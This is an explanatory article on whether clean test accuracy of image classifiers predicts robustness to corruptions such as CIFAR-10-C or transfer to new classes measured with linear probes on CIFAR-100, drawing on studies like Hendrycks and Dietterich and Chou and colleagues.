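# What clean test accuracy predicts: robustness to image corruptions compared with transfer to new classes

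## What are the two kinds of shift, and how is success on each measured?

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label using numbers (the weights) learned from labelled images. Researchers usually report a network's clean test accuracy, which is the share of held-out, unaltered images from the same source as the training images that it labels correctly. Papers often call this in-distribution (ID) accuracy and call images from a different source or process out-of-distribution (OOD).

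Suppose a buyer must choose between two networks with clean accuracies of 94.1% and 94.6%, either to sort images from a cheap camera in poor light or to tell apart kinds of object that were in neither network's training data. Many users act as if the half point of clean accuracy helps with either choice. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a public repository holds several sets of weights for one network design, people usually take the set with the highest reported accuracy. The software library PyTorch, for example, offers a number of designs in v1 and v2 editions, and v2 scores higher on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Users often cannot tell what else changed in training between the two editions, so they have little besides accuracy to go on.

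### Features and the output layer

All of a classifier's layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the output layer, predicts the class from those features. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel) and might reach the output layer as 512 features.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write the output layer as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where the vector $h$ holds the features, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. With ten classes and 512 features, $W$ has ten rows of 512 weights. $Wh + b$ gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest score. This is a linear classifier, so it can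 only separate classes with flat boundaries. If no flat boundary separates the features of cats from those of dogs, no choice of $W$ will separate them either, and the earlier layers have to produce features that a flat boundary can separate.

### The same classes in worse images

The standard small example is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has the other 10,000, with exactly 1,000 per class.

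Adding a random amount to every colour value in one of the thousand test images of cats makes the image grainy, but "cat" is still the right answer. This is a corruption shift, in which the images get worse while the classes stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe everyday causes of such corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Gaussian noise can come from low light, defocus blur from an out-of-focus lens, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and pixellation from enlarging a low-resolution image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also produced CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images.

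Their formal measure, corruption robustness, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Robustness to corruptions is how often the classifier $f$ still returns the correct label $y$ after a corruption $c$ from a set $C$ is applied to an image $x$ from the ordinary source $D$, averaged over images and corruptions. The measure is an average because nobody chooses the noise to defeat a particular network. Adversarial robustness is a harsher test of how a network does when an attacker searches for the worst possible small change to each image. A network may do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

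### New classes in ordinary images

The second kind of shift keeps the images clean but changes the classes. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10's, and Krizhevsky and his co-workers took both collections from the same pool of 80 million small images. It has 100 classes, including tulips, wardrobes and tractors, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. None of them is a CIFAR-10 class, though some are similar. For instance, CIFAR-100 has a class of pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 excludes from both its automobile and truck classes, and it has leopards, lions and tigers but no house cats.

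Reusing a CIFAR-10 network for CIFAR-100 involves a class shift, because the images show classes that were absent from training. A lion in CIFAR-100 may be as sharp as any cat in CIFAR-10, but training on CIFAR-10 never required the network to tell lions from tigers.

Papers use different names for these shifts. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two separate axes, using "covariate shift" for familiar categories under changed conditions, such as night-time images, and "semantic shift" for new categories. Chou and colleagues call them label-preserving and class-level shifts. Many papers report plain "OOD accuracy" for either, so a reader comparing papers can easily mistake a finding about corrupted images for one about new classes.

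### Two ways of keeping score

For corrupted images the scoring is simple:

1. Train the network on the 50,000 clean training images.
2. Corrupt the test images.
3. Run the trained network on them as it stands, with its features and its output layer untouched.
4. Count the correct answers.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs on corruptions it has not seen before.

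New classes rule this procedure out. A CIFAR-10 network has ten rows in its output layer and none of them stands for "tulip", so for a tulip it can only return one of ten wrong answers. Scoring it at all takes some surgery:

1. Throw the output layer away.
2. Freeze the rest, so that the features can no longer change.
3. Run the labelled CIFAR-100 training images through the frozen part and record their features.
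4. Train a new linear classifier, with 100 rows, to read the new labels off those features.
5. Measure its accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images.

The new classifier is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced probes to measure how easily a linear classifier could identify the class from each layer of a network, without altering the network. They noted that a probe can also use different labels from those the network was trained on. Because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best, so a poor score is unlikely to come from bad luck in fitting the probe.

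Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used both a probe (a logistic regression on the features just before the output layer) and fine-tuning, in which the whole network goes on training on the new task. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy, but it also changes the features, so the result no longer measures the original ones.

Accuracy on corrupted images tests the features and the old output layer together, with no new training. Probe accuracy tests only the features, and it requires training the probe on 50,000 labelled examples of the new task. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets 10% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. A score of 50% is mediocre on corrupted CIFAR-10 but far above chance on CIFAR-100.

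### What it means to "predict"

Clean accuracy predicts success after a shift if models with higher clean accuracy also tend to score higher after the shift. Testing this requires many models, because each one provides only a single pair of accuracies. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) train many models on the same kind of data and test each on both a clean and a shifted test set. They then plot one point per model, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Clean accuracy is informative if the points lie close to a rising line, but not if they form a shapeless cloud. For new classes, the same chart works with probe accuracy on the vertical axis.

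Two numbers summarise such a chart. Pearson's $r$ runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the best-fitting straight line accounts for, and with a single predictor it equals $r$ squared. Chou and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues report $r$, while Miller and colleagues report $R^2$, so their figures should be converted to the same measure before they are compared. For example, an $r$ of 0.7 is an $R^2$ of only 0.49.

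There is a complication with percentages. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, whereas going from 98% to 99% removes half of all the errors that remain, and a plain axis draws both steps at the same size. Miller and colleagues therefore put both accuracies through the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. It sends 50% to 0 and stretches the scale toward both ends. The step from 50% to 51% becomes 0.025 and the step from 98% to 99% becomes 0.27, about eleven times as long. (Kornblith and colleagues use the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which has much the same effect.)

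Four invented networks show the difference this makes:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Clean, probit | Corrupted, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 93.3% | 69.1% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 99.4% | 93.3% | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In percentages, the points lie on a curve. Each extra percentage point of clean accuracy comes with about two on corrupted images between A and B, and with more than five between C and D. On the probit scale, the corrupted value is always the clean value minus 1, so the points lie on a straight line and $r$ rises from 0.98 to exactly 1. A perfect correlation doesn't make these networks robust, since A loses 34 percentage points to the corruption and even D loses 6. Miller and colleagues also found in real data that shifted accuracy could be highly predictable from clean accuracy and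 still be much lower.

If the corrupted scores of B and C were swapped, so that B got 84.1% and C got 69.1%, $r$ on the probit scale would fall to 0.8 and $R^2$ to 0.64. That is still a strong correlation across the four networks. But a buyer choosing between only B and C by clean accuracy would take C and get 15 points lower accuracy on corrupted images.

### Which set of networks?

The correlation between clean accuracy and success on a shift is measured across a set of networks, and it can change with the set chosen. Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 networks on ImageNet under the same settings and found that ImageNet accuracy correlated at $r = 0.99$ with probe accuracy averaged over 12 other image datasets. When they used publicly released weights instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

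The range of accuracies in the set also matters, because a trend that is obvious over a wide range may be hard to see over a narrow one. The testbed of Miller and colleagues has more than 3,000 trained models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to modern networks, and includes both very poor and very good classifiers. Chou and colleagues varied the training settings of each design (four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds, for 48 networks per design and optimizer), and all their networks had clean accuracies between 88% and 95%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports an even narrower set of five training runs that differed in their random seeds, under another kind of shift, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes. Accuracy on the worst-served group of examples before the shift did not correlate strongly with the same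 measure after it, although five runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

The buyer comparing networks that score 94.1% and 94.6% also faces sampling error. On 10,000 test images, a score near 94% has a 95% margin of error of about half a point either way, so the two networks may not differ in clean accuracy.

The remaining question is how closely accuracy on corrupted images and probe accuracy on new classes each follow clean accuracy across a given set of networks. Published results disagree on both, so a single paper is not enough to settle either. Chou and colleagues found that clean accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images but a weak predictor for new classes. The opposite is suggested by the 16 networks of Kornblith and colleagues for new classes, and by the results of Miller and colleagues on Gaussian noise for corrupted images.

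## What is CIFAR-10-C, and what does a score on it mean?

CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it as a small, quick version of ImageNet-C, their main benchmark, which applies the same kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs. They wrote a short program for each kind of corruption and ran it on every test image at five strengths, called severities. Each copy keeps its original's label.

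The benchmark has 15 main corruptions in four groups. Hendrycks and Dietterich added one extra corruption per group for researchers to use while adjusting a method, so that the main 15 stay unseen until the final test.

| Group | Main corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
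| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixellation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light arriving in discrete units. Impulse noise gives scattered pixels the wrong values, as bit errors can. The elastic corruption stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens.

The CIFAR-10-C download has one file for each corruption (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*). Each file contains the same 10,000 test images at five severities, ordered from 1 to 5, and all the files share one list of labels. There are 750,000 images for the 15 main corruptions and 950,000 for all 19.

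### How the programs damage an image

The software library yamle includes a version of the original code, adapted to handle several image sizes. For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the colour values to run from 0 to 1 and adds a separate random number to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. It then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The standard deviation of the noise depends on the severity. At severity 5 it is 0.10, or about 26 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

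For defocus blur, the program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. At severity 5, the average covers a 3 × 3 block of pixels with nearly equal weights, so each pixel's original value makes up about a ninth of its new value. For pixellation, the program shrinks the image to a coarser grid by averaging pixels, then enlarges it back to 32 × 32.

| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Defocus blur: pixel's weight in its own new value | Pixellation: size of the coarser grid |
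|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 84% | 30 × 30 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 62% | 28 × 28 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 45% | 27 × 27 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 20% | 24 × 24 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 11% | 20 × 20 |

The steps between severity levels are uneven, so "severity 4" only means worse than 3 and milder than 5. Severity levels also aren't comparable between CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C ranges from 0.08 to 0.38, so the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C.

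This control over the damage is the benchmark's main strength. A researcher can raise the noise step by step on the same photographs and see where a network starts to fail. Photographs that were noisy when taken would also differ in subject and lighting. Some of the programs use randomness (each image gets its own fog cloud, for example), so Hendrycks and Dietterich urge users of ImageNet-C to test on the stored images instead of generating new ones.

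### Errors relative to AlexNet

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich did not simply average the error rates, because some corruptions are much harder than others. They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

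The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. A second measure first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

The average of its 15 values is the relative mCE.

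The two measures can point in opposite directions. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean ImageNet images wrong and, averaged over the severities, 88.6% of those with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50, a newer and more accurate network, gets 23.9% of the clean images wrong and has a CE of 80% for Gaussian noise, which works out at about 71% of the noisy images. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on both. But noise adds 47 points to its error rate and only 45 to AlexNet's, so its relative CE is 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. (Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, but some later designs that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested did much better, with 80.1% for a large network called ResNeXt-101.)

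ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is therefore its error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the corruptions, rather than the percentage of images it gets wrong. Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives more weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. AlexNet's error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so one extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise.

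### The average on CIFAR-10-C

Most papers on CIFAR-10-C do not scale scores by AlexNet's errors. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that averages accuracy over corruption types and severities, weighting them all equally. A score of 80% there means that the network labelled 80% of the corrupted images correctly.

Papers can use the same name for a CIFAR-10-C score but compute it differently. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) reports an "mCE" that is a plain average of error rates, not normalized by AlexNet's. Papers also test on different sets of images. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) averages over 15 corruptions and all severities, while *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses all 19 corruptions and gives a separate average for each severity. *Towards Reliable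 Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which covers methods that adjust a network while it processes the test images, uses only severity 5, so its accuracies will look worse than the same network's average over all severities. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) avoids this confusion by reporting the average over all corruptions but using the original 15 for comparisons with RobustBench.

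Even when two papers average in the same way, the average can hide a lot. Here are two invented networks, with their mean accuracy on each group of main corruptions:

| Group (number of corruptions) | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3) | 60% | 84% |
| Blur (4) | 85% | 66% |
| Weather (4) | 88% | 88% |
| Digital (4) | 82% | 83% |
| Average over the 15 corruptions | 80% | 80% |
| Average over the 4 groups | 78.75% | 80.25% |

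P and Q would tie on the leaderboard. In poor light, which mainly adds noise to a camera's images, Q is better by 24 points, but P is probably the better choice for a lens that is slightly out of focus. Averaging over groups puts Q ahead only because noise has three corruptions and the other groups have four. The groups also differ between papers. *FDSML* (2026), on a method for learning image features, puts brightness in the digital group and the elastic corruption in a fifth group of its own.

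Hendrycks and Dietterich found a real case on ImageNet-C. A Multigrid network and an MSDNet, which both process an image at several scales at once, each had a clean error of 24.6%, and their mCEs were 73.3% and 73.6% respectively. Those scores don't reveal that the Multigrid network was noticeably better on noise. The MSDNet must have made up nearly all of the difference on other corruptions.

One network's error rates can vary just as widely across corruptions. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports CIFAR-10-C error rates from 24% for brightness to 55% for impulse noise, and warns against reading them as one overall claim about robustness. Accuracy also varies by class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-56 on several of the corruptions and found that dogs were the weakest class under most of them.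 Under Gaussian noise, the network mislabelled many other images as frogs, which made its accuracy on frog images strikingly high.

The formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. CIFAR-10-C weights its 15 corruptions equally by convention, so the score doesn't reflect how common fog or frost is. Croce and colleagues also publish results for each corruption and severity, so a buyer who knows what conditions a camera will face can compute a more relevant average by weighting those results to match.

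### Copies of the same photographs

The main part of CIFAR-10-C has 750,000 images, made from only 10,000 photographs in 75 versions each. For a network that averages 80%, the 95% margin of error is therefore somewhere between 0.09 and 0.8 points. The lower figure would apply if the images were 750,000 independent draws, and the higher one if the network got each photograph either right in all 75 versions or wrong in all 75.

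The clean test uses the same 10,000 photographs as CIFAR-10-C, without the corruptions. If a network happens to do slightly better on these photographs than it would on another 10,000 from the same source, its clean score will be slightly too high. Its corrupted score will be too, especially at low severities, where the copies look almost like the originals. Across many networks, this shared luck raises the correlation between the two scores. It doesn't raise the correlation between clean accuracy and probe accuracy on CIFAR-100, which uses different photographs, so clean accuracy has a small advantage in predicting CIFAR-10-C scores.

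The advantage is probably minor when the networks' clean accuracies differ by several points, because luck adds about half a point at most. It matters more for the buyer's two networks, which are only half a point apart. A researcher can remove it by measuring clean accuracy on half of the photographs and accuracy under corruption on corrupted copies of the other half.

### Training on the test corruptions

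The rules forbid training on the benchmark's corruptions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich allow other distortions, such as uniform noise. They also allow ordinary data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images (by cropping or mirroring them, for instance) so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Nobody has specified exactly how much a distortion must differ from the forbidden ones to be allowed.

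Rusak, Schott and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained networks with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise and found the benefit spread surprisingly well to other corruptions. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 main corruptions and speckle noise is one of the extras, so the noise scores of such a network no longer show how it handles unfamiliar corruptions, though its scores on fog or blur still do. Training with noise doesn't always help, even on noise corruptions. When Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with uniform noise, using a method called stability training, its mCE rose at every setting they tried, and it got no better on the noise corruptions.

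RobustBench lists one network trained with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch, with a note that this noise is part of the test. The network scores 85.04% on CIFAR-10-C, 11.6 points above the leaderboard's normally trained network, though the two also differ in design. Gaussian noise is one of 15 corruptions, so it can account for at most 6.7 points of the gap, and at least 4.9 points must come from the others. Shot and impulse noise look enough like Gaussian noise that gains on them could account for the rest.

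*AugMix* (2019) proposes a method that mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image. It cut the average error of a ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10-C by 16.6 points compared with standard augmentation, and the error fell for every corruption at every severity. A gain that broad is harder to put down to one leaked corruption. But an alteration need not share a corruption's name to resemble it, and earlier research, which Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, recount, found that some augmentations worked well only because they were similar to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. (That research also led to CIFAR-10-C-bar, a second test set with deliberately dissimilar corruptions.)

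### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the best score on the CIFAR-10-C leaderboard of RobustBench was 92.78%, which two entries shared. A few of its 23 entries show how loosely the two accuracies can be tied once training methods differ:

| Training | Design | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix (augmentation, stability training and added noise) | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.73% | 92.78% |
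| Adversarial training with AugMix | ResNet-18 | 94.75% | 89.60% |
| Adversarial training with large perturbations | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.32% | 76.78% |
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% |

The standard network and the ResNet-18 differ by 0.03 points on clean images but by 16 points on corrupted ones. The network with 85.32% clean accuracy also beats the standard one on corrupted images, by more than 3 points. These entries don't fairly represent image classifiers, since nearly all of them come from papers that set out to improve robustness and only one had standard training. But they do show that a buyer can't tell from clean accuracy whether a network has had robustness training.

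The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2022, so it may well understate what is now possible. Researchers have kept using CIFAR-10-C in 2025 and 2026, often to compare training methods rather than to set a record. *FDSML*, for example, reports that its method lowered a ResNet-50's error on the blur group from 35.49% to 27.08%, still far above the leaders' average error of 7.22%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich kept a similar list for ImageNet-C, restricted to ResNet-50 networks. The best mCE is 53.6%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The network with the best mCE has a clean error of 24.2%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 23.85%.

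### Are noise and blur still unfamiliar?

A corruption tests how well a network handles unfamiliar images only if the training images didn't already contain it. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer meets this condition for models trained on huge collections of web images, such as LAION, because the web has many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A model might then score high because its training images included similar corruptions.

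The LAION-C paper offers three kinds of evidence. First, a search of LAION for the names of the corruptions and related ideas easily found similar-looking pictures. Second, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall distribution of features in two sets of images, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, the paper's own replacement for ImageNet-C. Third, many models reached a plateau on ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C stayed low and widely spread.

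LAION-C has six artificial distortions, each at five intensities. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The images belong to 16 broad classes. Fine-tuning one large model on these distortions raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6% and on stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, so many of the distorted images still contain enough information to be classified correctly.

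The evidence from difficulty is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues set the intensities so that either people or a standard model would drop to chance at the highest one. The test would therefore be hard even if the corruptions were familiar. The distance measure describes whole collections and can't show that a particular model learned from a particular kind of blur. The search shows that such pictures are in the data, but not how much they help.

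The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of LAION-C, although people still did better on the most intense version of a distortion that breaks the image into bent vertical lines. Li and colleagues conclude that these models really have become better at handling unexpected images, so exposure to noise and blur in training can't be the whole explanation.

For CIFAR-10-C, the objection depends on how a network was trained. A network trained only on the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 training images has had little chance to learn about heavy noise, so the corruptions remain a fair test for it. A network pretrained on web-scale data may not be comparable, and a chart that includes both kinds could make differences in exposure to corruptions look like differences in robustness.

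### Real cameras and larger images

The programs damage a finished picture, usually in one way at a time. In a real camera, noise enters before the software sharpens and compresses the image, and a photo of a dark scene may have noise, motion blur and low contrast at once. CIFAR-10-C has no images of that kind, so a good score is only indirect evidence about the buyer's cheap camera. In 2022 Croce and colleagues added the 3D Common Corruptions set to their ImageNet leaderboard, partly because its corruptions are more realistic. Hendrycks and Dietterich also point to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs on which accuracy falls sharply.

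The small size of the images also limits what a CIFAR-10-C score means. Blurring over 3 × 3 pixels removes much of the detail in an image 32 pixels wide but is barely visible in one 1,000 pixels wide. In an early guide to the benchmarks, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that improvements on CIFAR-10-C may be much less indicative of improvements on ImageNet-C.

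## What happens when the same networks face both shifts?

Most studies measure robustness to corruption on one set of networks and transfer to new classes on another. If clean accuracy predicts robustness well but transfer badly, the reason could be the kind of shift or the choice of networks. Testing the same networks on both shifts removes the second explanation. Chou and colleagues did this with small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues had made a similar comparison with 39 ImageNet classifiers in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), but got a different result for transfer.

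### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Chou and colleagues trained five designs of convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. ResNet-18 has shortcuts that let information skip layers, while VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers. DenseNet-121 connects each layer in a block to every later layer in that block. MobileNet and EfficientNet-B0 aim for good accuracy with little computation. They also trained two larger ResNets (34 and 50) and two smaller VGGs (13 and 16) to see whether size mattered.

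They trained the five main designs with two optimizers, which are rules for adjusting the weights after each batch of training images. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the batch, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. AdamW also adapts the step size for each weight. With either optimizer, weight decay pulls all the weights slightly toward zero at every step.

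The 48 networks for each design and optimizer came from a 4 × 4 grid of learning rates and weight decays, with three random seeds per combination. The grid values differed between designs. The ResNets trained with SGD had learning rates of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and weight decays from 0.0002 to 0.000025, so the largest value on each axis was 8 times the smallest. For every other design trained with SGD, the largest value on each axis was 27 times the smallest.

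The networks were trained from random weights for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, with a learning rate that fell smoothly to zero. The only augmentation was random cropping and mirroring, so training included none of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

All the networks ended with a training accuracy above 99% and a clean test accuracy between 88% and 95%. Some runs probably missed these limits, since the published p-value for EfficientNet-B0 with AdamW fits about 33 networks instead of 48. Chou and colleagues chose a grid ranging from too little regularization to too much because they wanted networks with similar clean accuracy but different success on new classes. The sweep is therefore a hard test of clean accuracy as a predictor, closer to choosing among several good networks than to comparing good networks with bad ones.

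### New classes

Chou and colleagues scored the networks on new classes with linear probes trained on CIFAR-100. Their conference poster gives the correlation between clean accuracy and probe accuracy for each set of networks:

| Design | SGD: $r$ | SGD: pairs ranked correctly | AdamW: $r$ | AdamW: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 55% | 0.76 | 77% |
| VGG-19 | −0.96 | 9% | 0.41 | 63% |
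| MobileNet | −0.89 | 15% | 0.12 | 54% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 | 32% | 0.51 | 67% |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.24 | 42% | 0.45 | 65% |

Each percentage is how often the network with the higher clean accuracy, out of two drawn at random, also has the higher probe accuracy. Choosing between the two at random would give 50%. The percentages come from the formula $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which assumes that the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution, so they are approximate.

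Chou and colleagues describe the correlations of clean accuracy and similar measures as weak and inconsistent. The correlations are inconsistent, but several are strong. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, clean accuracy has an almost perfect negative correlation with probe accuracy, so the networks that did best on CIFAR-10 had the least useful features for CIFAR-100. Buyers who knew this could choose the network with the lowest clean accuracy for CIFAR-100. But they can't tell from clean accuracy alone whether the correlation is positive or negative, and finding out requires labelled images of the new classes.

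The sign of the correlation depends heavily on the optimizer. All five AdamW correlations are positive and average 0.45, while four of the five SGD correlations are negative, and the five average −0.49. The average of all ten is −0.02, which would look like no relation.

The extra sizes, trained only with SGD, show the same pattern as the rest of their families. The correlation is −0.16 for ResNet-34 and −0.05 for ResNet-50, compared with −0.49 for VGG-13 and −0.87 for VGG-16. The experiment can't separate the effect of the design from that of the SGD grid, which was narrower only for the ResNets. More extreme settings might have produced a clear trend among the ResNets too, so clean accuracy could be misleading for choosing among them as well as among VGGs.

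A second test used images from ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to suit the networks. The correlation was 0.20 for ResNet-18 and −0.90 for VGG-19, both trained with SGD. These values are close to the 0.17 and −0.96 on CIFAR-100, so the pattern is not specific to that dataset. But both tests used the same networks, so the second adds little evidence about other networks.

Measures of how much the same networks' features vary within a class had fairly strong positive correlations with probe accuracy in nearly every set, so the probe scores were not too noisy to predict. The networks differed in how useful their features were for new classes, and clean accuracy often failed to reflect those differences.

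*Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, a 2025 workshop version of the study, considers only new classes. It concludes that conventional measures don't reliably predict success across designs, sizes, optimizers and datasets. The 2026 paper adds corrupted images and shows that this conclusion doesn't hold for them.

### Corrupted images

When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, clean accuracy predicted robustness better than the other measures they compared, although they note that "it does not always work". The clear link between feature variation and success on new classes did not extend to corruptions.

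Calling clean accuracy the strongest predictor means only that the other measures in this sweep did worse, so its correlation could still be moderate. The result supports using clean accuracy ahead of those measures, but it doesn't show that the network with higher clean accuracy will nearly always do better.

The published evidence is also narrower than the name CIFAR-10-C suggests. The paper's appendix covers 6 of the 19 corruptions:

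| Group | Shown in the appendix | Main corruptions not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | shot, impulse |
| Blur | none | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | fog, brightness | snow, frost |
| Digital | contrast, pixellation, JPEG compression | elastic |

The result on Gaussian noise offers some support to the buyer with a cheap camera in poor light, but very little to one worried about an out-of-focus lens, because the appendix has no results for blur. The captions also don't give a severity level. This matters because many of the mildest corruptions barely change an image, so accuracy on them will naturally follow clean accuracy. The correlation may also be slightly higher because a network that happens to do well on these particular test photographs will tend to do well on both the clean and corrupted versions.

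The appendix reports corruption results only for networks trained with SGD. For these networks, the two shifts can be compared directly because the designs and the training grid are the same. Clean accuracy was the best available predictor of performance on corrupted images, but its correlation with success on new classes was at most 0.17 and was strongly negative for two of the five designs. For most of the AdamW networks, clean accuracy predicted success on new classes moderately well, so the gap between the two shifts could well be smaller there.

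The two tests also differ in scoring, because only the new classes need a new output layer. Clean accuracy predicts results on one test better than on the other, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the shift and how much from the scoring.

An average over many test images can also hide a group of images on which networks with higher accuracy before the shift tend to have lower accuracy after it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that strong positive correlations between accuracy before and after a shift often arise because researchers pool very different test images. Its method searches the shifted test set for a subset where the correlation disappears or reverses. It found such subsets across widely used benchmarks, each made up of images with a common theme.

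Two invented networks show how this can happen. The first has a clean accuracy of 95% and the second 90%. On 9,000 of the corrupted images, the first gets 80% right and the second 70%. On the remaining 1,000, the first gets 30% right and the second 50%. The first network is more accurate overall, at 75% to 68%, but it is the worse choice for anyone whose images resemble the last 1,000. Finding such a subset shows that a high correlation for a whole corruption may not hold for every kind of image within it. But a search can turn up unusual subsets, so finding one doesn't show how often users will encounter such images.

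### The earlier comparison on ImageNet

Djolonga and colleagues collected 39 models from 12 groups, with up to 900 million parameters each. Some were trained only on ImageNet, and others were first trained on far larger datasets. The set also included self-supervised models, which first learn from unlabeled images. All the final models classified images into the ImageNet classes.

The researchers scored each model on 23 robustness metrics without adapting it to the changed images. One metric used ImageNet-C, while others used newly collected photographs, objects in unusual poses, or video frames, so the average score measures much more than robustness to corruption.

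To measure transfer, the researchers used 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Some tasks used ordinary photographs, some used medical or satellite images, and others, mostly synthetic, required understanding where objects are in a scene. The researchers fine-tuned the networks instead of using probes, so training could partly correct features that suited a task badly.

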